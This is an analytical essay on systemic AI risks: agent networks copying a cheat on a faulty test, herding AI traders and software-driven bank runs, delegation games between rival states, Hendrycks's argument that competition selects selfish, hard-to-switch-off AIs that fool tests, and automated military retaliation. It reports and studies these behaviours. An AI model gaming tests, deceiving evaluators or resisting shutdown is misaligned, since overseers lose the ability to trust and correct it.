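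The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this cheating. At most six agents per network could have copied it directly in that first round, but about twenty cheated, or 11% of those free to do so. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated, although none had seen another agent cheat. In the networks, many copies of one model probably saw the same discouraging results and started cheating independently, and their neighbours copied them. The figures of 44% and 2% therefore combine correlated behaviour with contagion.

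The cheating did not carry over well to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. When Vaid ran the networks on a different problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with a planted cheater among them, so the spread of cheating in these experiments depended heavily on the task.

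Copying also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all Claude models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### What central banks expect from AI traders

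Financial regulators worry mostly about correlated behaviour. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the concern in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. If AI agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. Breeden thought this more likely if the agents had drifted from their original goals.

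The speech describes a possible mechanism but gives little evidence that it is already at work. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank of England was building simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. It had told Parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

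Breeden suggested that agents' objectives might include public policy goals, and that markets might need a type of circuit breaker that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a rule suits correlated behaviour because nobody has to identify the faulty model first. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a possible break with the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were sufficient.

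The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national regulators coordinate, has focused on individual firms. In a consultation report that month, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. The practices include model selection and human oversight, according to the law firm Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB argues that responsible AI adoption by firms makes the whole financial system more stable.

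Firms can each choose an AI model responsibly and still end up with correlated behaviour. Suppose that 50 banks test the available models carefully and all choose the same one because it is the most accurate. All 50 now share whatever flaw that model has. No bank can discover this by examining only itself, so somebody has to count how many firms depend on the same model.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about that kind of dependence in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets widely (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He had given a similar warning about herding in February 2025 (Fitzgerald, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*, 2025).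 In Milan, he said that generative AI was still not widely used for autonomous trading.

Alarm about AI risks has grown faster than the evidence for them. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. But the worries it listed were cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, all of which could do serious damage even if no two trading agents behaved alike.

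### Bank runs by software

Barr's other warning concerned ordinary savers. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once. Most customers rarely move their money, which gives a bank time to respond to trouble. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that AI agents might detect signs of strain, or just a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits automatically. A run could then be over within minutes.

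Withdrawals triggered by a difference in interest rates may be harder to prevent than those triggered by fear of a bank failure. Deposit insurance promises savers their money back if a bank fails, so an agent managing an insured deposit has little reason to withdraw it out of fear. But the agent still has a strong reason to move the deposit to a bank that pays a better rate, and if many agents do so, a bank can lose its funding without any panic.

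Bank runs can combine correlated behaviour with contagion. If many agents run the same model and react to the same news, they withdraw together. If each agent also watches how many others have withdrawn, one withdrawal can prompt the next. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each with an agent that withdraws only after 10 others have. One nervous customer who withdraws on their own doesn't trigger the agents, but if 10 customers do so, the other 90 agents follow at once.

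Greater variety could make this bank less safe. Suppose instead that one agent leaves on a rumour, a second leaves after one departure, a third after two, and so on up to the hundredth. The rumour would then empty the bank, but if the second agent waited for two departures instead of one, the run would stop after one customer. One bank could therefore fail while another with almost identical depositors survived, and a regulator could not predict this from the average caution of the customers' agents.

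*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such a run unlikely any time soon. Savers would first have to give agents access to their accounts, and banks would have to let the agents in. According to Barr's speech six weeks later, major banks had already found some agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable permission. It is mildly reassuring that the banks noticed, but agents do not share depositors' inertia, so that inertia offers no protection once a customer has let an agent manage their money.

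Barr's proposed safeguards would restore some of the lost delay. They include explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Asking customers to confirm each large transfer would slow a run to roughly the speed at which they respond. Breeden doubts that people can approve everything agents do, but banks could require consent only for large transfers.

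### Diversity and shared restraint

The usual remedy for correlated behaviour is diversity. If some agents buy when a falling price leads others to sell, their buying counteracts the fall. The Flash Crash ended only when enough buyers returned. But diversity helps only if agents make different decisions under stress and those who disagree with the crowd have enough money to affect the price. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that having different suppliers is a poor indicator of whether agents will decide differently.

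Keeping people in a market is one way to preserve differences in behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole meeting, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier proposed keeping markets segmented to preserve a human fallback. He worries mainly that AI agents will learn to predict people while people remain unable to predict the agents. A segment run by people would also be less likely to share the models' flaws, although people panic together too.

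Similarity between agents also has advantages. If most agents run on a few models, a developer can fix a flaw in every agent that uses its model at once, and Breeden's idea of building public goals into agents' objectives would need the cooperation of only a few companies. Copies might also find it easier to show restraint, because an agent facing a copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same decision and so has less reason to fear being exploited.

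Vaid's results support part of this argument. The cheat would not have spread in a team made up entirely of agents like Claude Opus 5.5. That shows a population can share a good habit as well as a bad one, but it is not evidence that copies restrain themselves because they expect other copies to do so. The agents worked together on the same problem and had nothing to lose if a teammate behaved differently.

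Shared restraint can also cause harm. The danger may pass if two opposing defence systems both hold fire after an ambiguous radar reading, but if every trading agent stops buying because the market looks dangerous, sellers find no buyers and the price collapses.

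## Competition that moves decisions from people to machines

Both scenarios begin before any machine misbehaves, when people hand machines decisions they would rather make themselves. A rival is enough to make even careful generals and managers do this, because what one side gains by keeping people in charge depends on what the other side does.

### A game of delegation

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to keep people in charge of their weapons or hand control to machines. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) analysed a similar choice, whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of thinking). Their payoffs also fit the choice about weapons. A higher number means a better outcome for that state.

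| One side | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in charge | Keeps people in charge | 3 | 5 |
| Automates | Keeps people in charge | 4 | 3 |
| Automates | Automates | 2 | 1 |
| Keeps people in charge | Automates | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores higher by automating, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival automates. So both sides automate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping people in charge.

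In the assurance game, a side that trusts its rival to keep people in charge does better by doing the same, because it earns 5 that way and only 3 by automating. Once both sides keep people in charge, neither has a reason to switch. But they can also get stuck automating, earning 1 each, because a side that returned to human control alone would get 0.

The amount of trust this takes depends on how badly a lone holdout does. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps people in charge. Keeping people in charge then earns 5p on average, and automating earns 3p + (1 − p), so human control is the better choice if p is above one third. If the holdout would probably lose a war, 0 is too generous a payoff. At −10, p has to be above 11/13, or about 85%. Two states that both want human control could therefore automate anyway, because neither is 85% sure of the other. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum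 warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these thresholds are purely illustrative.)

### Enforcement and verification

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information about the other side, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Verification by an inspector who could see into both militaries would solve the assurance game. It would not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knew its rival had kept people in charge would still automate to get 4 instead of 3. Preventing that requires enforcement, in the form of a penalty for automating.

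With these numbers, a penalty above 2 for automating makes human control the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 1.5 is too small for that, but it lowers the payoff for automating alone from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side does better to keep human control if it expects the other to do the same. Inspection can give both sides grounds for that expectation, so even weak enforcement may be worth having.

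Repetition can also penalize cheating. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each would automate permanently after catching the other doing so. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating brings no net gain if each side values next year at least half as much as this one. But a successful surprise attack could end the game in one round, leaving no later years in which to punish the cheater.

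Verifying human control would be difficult. A drone can look the same whether a person or a program approves its shots, and its owner might switch from one to the other with a software update. Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (Lowy Institute, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which the US ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. This might deter Moscow, but only if Moscow believes the ships really carry such weapons. Proving that weapons are *not* automated is presumably at least as hard, since a single hidden setting would be enough to automate them.

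### Which game the generals are playing

The leaders in "Automated Warfare" wish that every country would automate less. This preference fits both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint beats mutual automation in both. The games differ in what a leader would do if certain that the adversary had kept people in charge, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say what these leaders would do.

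Their leaders have a defensive motive, which suggests an assurance game. But they fear a new weapon that shortens their warning time, and an adversary could launch it on a human order. Confirming that people still ran the other side's military would not remove that fear. Verification would have to cover the weapon as well, and if it could not, automating might be the better choice whatever the adversary did. The story is therefore best read as an assurance game that the new weapon pushes towards a prisoner's dilemma.

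Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine leaders who accept a 10% chance of human extinction from losing control of their weapons, because the alternative is a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removed all risk of defeat, this would be a good bet only for someone who thought extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. That would be a strange view, though perhaps not an impossible one in wartime, because an accident on either side would kill the leaders' own people too.

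The bet looks better to a leader whose opponent has already automated. If each side's automation carries an independent 10% risk, the opponent has already created a 10% risk for everyone, and joining in adds only 9 points, for a total of 19%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the same problem in the race to AGI, and take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

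Public statements matter for the same reason. Shinde reports that early in 2026, days after the Pentagon released an "AI First" strategy, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell". In an assurance game, a speech like that lowers the other side's estimate of p and could bring about the automation that both sides wanted to avoid, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it wouldn't change either side's best choice.

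Firms are usually closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that can cut its costs by automating has a reason to do so even if it knows its competitors will keep their staff, because it can then undercut them. Unlike states, though, firms are subject to a government that can penalize them for automating. The government may hesitate if foreign firms would escape the penalty, in which case states face the same dilemma on behalf of their firms.

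### Hendrycks's selection argument

The delegation game explains why people might hand over decisions, but not what kind of AI systems will receive them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will fill the world with selfish ones, even if nobody wants them. He starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which requires genes:

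- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies build different models and give them different goals and limits.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build on their old models, reuse data and training methods, and imitate their rivals.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more of the systems that are cheaper or more accurate.

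AI systems almost certainly meet these conditions, but so do web browsers, as Hendrycks points out. Chrome's victory over Internet Explorer may have harmed Microsoft, but it harmed nobody else. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

Whether a trait becomes common among AI agents depends on whether it helps or hinders their spread. Suppose 1% of the agents in use are hard to switch off, and in each generation firms make 1.2 copies of such an agent for every copy of an ordinary one. After 25 generations, about half of all agents are hard to switch off. If firms make 0.9 copies instead, the share falls below 0.1%.

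Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect dangerous traits to help AI agents compete. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will do worse whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. A company will keep an agent that is built into its daily operations because removing it is inconvenient. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent that gathers money and influence can achieve more for its owner.

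However, the step from "spreads" to "selfish" is partly a matter of definition. Hendrycks uses "selfish" about as broadly here as in the survey he wrote with colleagues, so almost any commercially successful AI system comes close to qualifying. The catastrophe requires narrower traits, which do not follow from selfishness in this sense. Hendrycks concedes in his appendix that a selfish agent need not seek power or preserve itself. Either trait can make an agent less fit. For example, an agent that hoards resources may lose to one that shares them with its allies.

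Natural selection also produces cooperation, as in vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks replies that the mechanisms behind this cooperation would mostly leave people out. AI systems would have reason to trade favours with people only while people had something to offer, and a tendency to favour relatives would lead AI systems to favour each other. Hendrycks is assuming AI systems that can manage without people, which today's cannot.

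### Would competition really favour dangerous traits?

Hendrycks argues that competition dictates which traits AI developers choose, and that selecting a model for its competitiveness amounts to natural selection. This is his answer to the objection that developers resemble dog breeders more than nature, because they train models towards the traits they want. Hendrycks and colleagues cite OpenAI as evidence that good intentions give way to competition. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and took on a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money. They add that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to focus more on safety, also came to see commercial products as necessary.

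Those cases show competition changing companies, but they are weak evidence about the models. Dog breeders can compete fiercely and still produce gentle dogs, because families want gentle dogs. Hendrycks gives a more relevant example from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later abandoned that approach for neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. They gave up a safety property for performance, but it doesn't follow that they would accept deception too.

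Developers can also interfere between generations. Hendrycks's more precise version of Lewontin's conditions requires that traits pass on "without developmental bias", and retraining a model to remove a trait is such a bias. In the example above, the hard-to-remove agents had a 20% advantage. If developers removed the trait from more than one in six of these agents' copies in each generation, it would decline despite that advantage.

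But developers can remove only what they detect. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. Hendrycks expects that a capable AI system could likewise recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Among deceptive agents, testing would then leave those skilled enough to avoid detection. This seems a better reason for worry than the general appeal to evolution, and it applies even if developers intend to choose safe models.

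Courts and customers punish companies for harm, but they can be slow, as Hendrycks and colleagues' example of the Ford Pinto shows. Under pressure from foreign competitors, Ford planned to design and build the car in just 25 months, and it put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. A jury held the company liable only after people had burned to death. Punishment also depends on detection. If breaking a law earns a company $1 million and the fine is $10 million, breaking it is profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught is under 10%, and an agent that hides its methods well lowers that chance. Lawsuits can still improve products that cause many separate accidents, but they are useless against a catastrophe that leaves no court to hear the case.

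Competition can also favour safety. Hendrycks notes that reliable cars sell better and that regulation affects which designs succeed. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years under a regulator that must approve aircraft before they fly. Hendrycks objects to the comparison with AI because aviation's rules were "written in blood", after crashes, whereas the rules for AI would have to come first.

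Buyers mostly reward safety that benefits them. A company has good reason to avoid an AI agent that lies to its managers, but less reason to avoid one that lies to competitors or regulators on its behalf. Competition among sellers should therefore favour agents that are loyal to their principals, but do little to protect everyone else. This conclusion is weaker than Hendrycks's, but such loyalty is enough to cause trouble when every agent's principal has rivals. Critch calls such competitive processes "agent-agnostic" because they can continue whichever firms or systems take part.

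### How much Anthropic has delegated to Claude

AI development is one industry with unusually detailed figures on how much work is delegated to machines. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company was delegating a growing share of its development work to AI systems, which was speeding the work up. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), which reported on a securities filing. Anthropic also estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

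The first of these figures measures who wrote the code, which doesn't tell us who decided what to build. It may also have risen less than it seems. The news site Tokenfeed reported that the company's June figures were 80% for production code and 90% with scripts and experiments included, so the September figure is hard to compare without knowing which code it includes.

Having AI write 90% of the code also does not make engineers ten times as productive. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a guess of less than a twofold gain at that level, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, which makes the engineer about 1.8 times as fast. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, staff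 estimated a fourfold gain, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to Tokenfeed.

The research figure is more relevant to the scenarios, because leading work involves making decisions. However, Anthropic obtained it by having its own models rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. In another internal test, Claude was asked what to do next at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

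METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked some of this by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of the benefit came from AI that assisted researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

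That inspection also shows how hard it would be for rivals to verify each other. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. A competitor deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to take METR's word for much of what it found.

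### How closely people supervise

Evidence on supervision is scarcer than evidence on output. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but the company contributed over 45 times as much code per engineer each day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Infobae reported. If reading a day's code took an engineer ten minutes in 2024, reading it all would now take seven and a half hours. People must either skim or leave much of the checking to AI. Using AI checkers has some support, since Tokenfeed reported that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed. But as the last section showed, AI checkers can share the blind spots of the systems they check.

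In a 2025 sample of conversations from Claude's wider user base, "automation", where people hand over a whole task, was more common than "augmentation", where they work through it with the model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, Anthropic suggested this was because Claude more often got things right the first time and users had grown more confident in it. Neither reason involves a rival, so people may delegate simply because it works, and a treaty or a fine for cheating would do little to change that.

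For a January 2026 report, Anthropic measured how much autonomy users gave Claude by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. A transcript can show that someone handed over a task in one message, but not whether they spent the next hour checking the result.

It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's delegation is due to competition. The company expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, and The Decoder reported that it wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. A company in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down, so the statement doesn't show which game Anthropic is in. Its plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its risk staff is better evidence, because it requires Anthropic to give something up.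 How much the plan would reassure a rival depends on what the evaluators are free to publish.

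## Automatic retaliation and what a flash war requires

A flash war like the one in "Automated Warfare" requires five conditions:

1. A warning system reports an attack that is not happening, or mistakes something ambiguous for one.
2. A machine on that side has the authority to strike back without a person's approval.
3. The opponent's machines have similar authority.
4. Each response provokes a larger one.
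5. Nobody has a working way to stop the exchange.

False alarms and weapons that fire by themselves exist in 2026, but no state has publicly given machines the authority to order a large counter-attack. The evidence on whether responses would escalate comes mainly from wargames. Governments have agreed on very few measures that would halt an exchange once it began.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

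On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought a real first strike would involve far more, and he correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly triggered a nuclear war.

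How close the incident came to nuclear war is debatable. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe his report, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order retaliation within minutes. But they would have had even less time to decide than Petrov did, and an officer they trusted would have just vouched for the alarm.

Petrov relied on his beliefs about how the United States would fight, which no satellite could measure. A human check of this kind is valuable because real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector scans for launches once a minute and raises a false alarm once in ten million scans, or about every 19 years. If a real attack comes once a century, more than five out of six alarms will be false.

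AI could make detection better or worse. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI detector on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and that an enemy might deceive or hack it. But a system that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

Having a person on watch is not enough if they simply trust the screen. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its bad advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 2003 it contributed to US Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft that their tracking system had misidentified.

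Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst when a technology is new and militaries expect too much of it. After some accidents they may trust it too little, which is also a problem if a good system could have exposed a false alarm. Training helps, but a little knowledge may not, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found overconfidence in AI among people with little knowledge and experience of it.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

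States might remove the human check anyway, because they fear responding too late. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

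A simple calculation shows how warning time affects the fear. Let F be the cost to a state of a war that it starts, S the cost of a war that its rival starts, and p the probability that the rival is about to attack. Waiting costs pS on average and striking first costs F, so striking first is the cheaper choice when:

p > F / S

If both sides' weapons would survive a first strike, it matters little who strikes first. With F at 90 and S at 100, a state would have to be 90% sure of an attack before striking first made sense. Shorter warning time raises S, because fewer of the state's missiles and leaders would escape. If the state has fast weapons too, F falls, because its own attack would catch more of the rival's forces. With F at 60 and S at 120, the state would only have to be 50% sure.

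The fear is reciprocal because each state's suspicion, p, depends on how suspicious it thinks the other is. Suppose, for illustration, that each state starts with a 20% suspicion of the other and adds a fraction k of the suspicion it believes the other has. If the two states are alike, then p = 0.2 + kp, so p = 0.2 / (1 − k). Suspicion settles at 40% when k is one half and at 60% when k is two thirds. At 60%, states with a threshold of 50% would attack even though neither had wanted a war, while states with a threshold of 90% would still wait.

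Schelling concluded that the balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) use this condition to predict that risky automation becomes more attractive to a country the more it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz's 2026 article suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. The states most motivated to automate may therefore also have the least money to test their systems.

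Fast conventional weapons can create the same pressure. Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, examined how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence through their speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. In a seminar that Sullivan summarised in *NTI Seminar*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner, but can also make it lose sooner. Fear of a quick defeat could lead a nuclear-armed state to automate a first strike. Less drastically, the state might plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or pre-delegate, giving a person or machine launch authority before a crisis begins.

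Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons are bound to cause an arms race and make crises less stable. Horowitz's 2026 article gives more weight to military caution. Leaders dislike having their choices limited, and armed forces want weapons that work. Both are reasons to keep people in control, at least where a state is confident that its arsenal would survive an attack.

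### Dead hands

A "dead hand" is a system that ensures retaliation even if an attack kills the leaders who would have ordered it. The Soviet Union developed one, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviets fully deployed it. In most of the accounts Horowitz reviews, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

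Perimeter therefore had more safeguards than the system in "Automated Warfare", which strikes back as soon as it detects an attack. A false detection would not have triggered Perimeter as long as somebody at the General Staff answered. If it had been triggered, local commanders would have received the order, so people might still have had to carry it out.

A dead hand can also make a crisis calmer. If the enemy knows that retaliation is certain, it gains little by striking first, which raises F in the calculation above. A leader who trusts the system can also wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. But if the system wrongly detects an attack when something else, such as an earthquake or a cyberattack, has cut communications, leaders cannot call off the launch.

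Russia may have gone further with Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. In theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, but Horowitz notes doubts about whether it exists. The US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

### Weapons that fire by themselves

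Some non-nuclear weapons can already fire automatically. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes protection systems on armoured vehicles that automatically try to shoot down incoming rockets, and ships' missile defences that crews can set to respond automatically. A person can often supervise these systems and intervene. The article argues that in cyber and electronic warfare, defenders have to let machines respond alone because waiting for a person would take too long.

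These defences meet the second and third conditions, since ships on both sides can carry them. But they mostly destroy incoming weapons, so the other side has little to retaliate for. They are more dangerous when they mistake an airliner or a neutral ship for a threat.

Attack drones are a more worrying case. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that these were the first such deaths Ukraine had documented.

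There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is somewhat weaker, since a drone without an antenna might fly to a fixed point. For this claim, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, who said the code on a small Nvidia computer showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Reporters saw such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in the story, though its account fits the physical evidence.

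"Fully autonomous" also needs some qualification. Investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose a target there, such as a propane tank. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). So a person chose to attack a place where civilians were likely to be, and the machine probably did not select its victims.

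Ukraine is also testing AI systems that choose their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, although Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. But both armies' drones attack targets on the ground and do not respond to each other's attacks, so there is no loop of retaliation between them. The Zaporizhzhia drones, however, could not be recalled after launch, so a ceasefire order could not have reached them in the air.

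### RAND's wargame

Nobody has observed two autonomous forces escalating against each other in a real crisis. The best-known attempt to simulate this is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. The game is set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against a China that dominates East Asia, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons.

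In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States then launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the adviser. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

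The misunderstanding began when China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. The allies lost patience and sank a Chinese submarine with people on board. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, caused casualties and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The game stopped there, but the US team said it would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

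Wong had wondered whether machines might destroy only each other, without anybody caring. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," she said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). She added that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

RAND lists escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results, but the moves in the Sasakawa account only partly support that. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans, and it would have confused them just as much at half the speed. The Japanese and American side, which had kept people in charge of most decisions, chose the deadliest step, sinking a crewed submarine. In this account, the game looks more like a series of misread signals than a flash war.

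RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and the losses are easier to bear. It judged escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the more cautious side also lost the initiative. This is the delegation problem again, since a state that expects others to exploit its restraint has a reason to abandon it.

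RAND called its report exploratory. One game cannot show how often any of this would happen, and different players might have read the blockade differently. There was also no version of the game without AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation the machines caused.

### Fewer reprisals for drones

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, included such a comparison in a later set of games, described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. An imaginary country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

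All three teams that had lost a crew proposed retaliatory military strikes, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with military officers, which supported the finding.

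Real incidents follow the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said that having a person on board "would have made a big, big difference".

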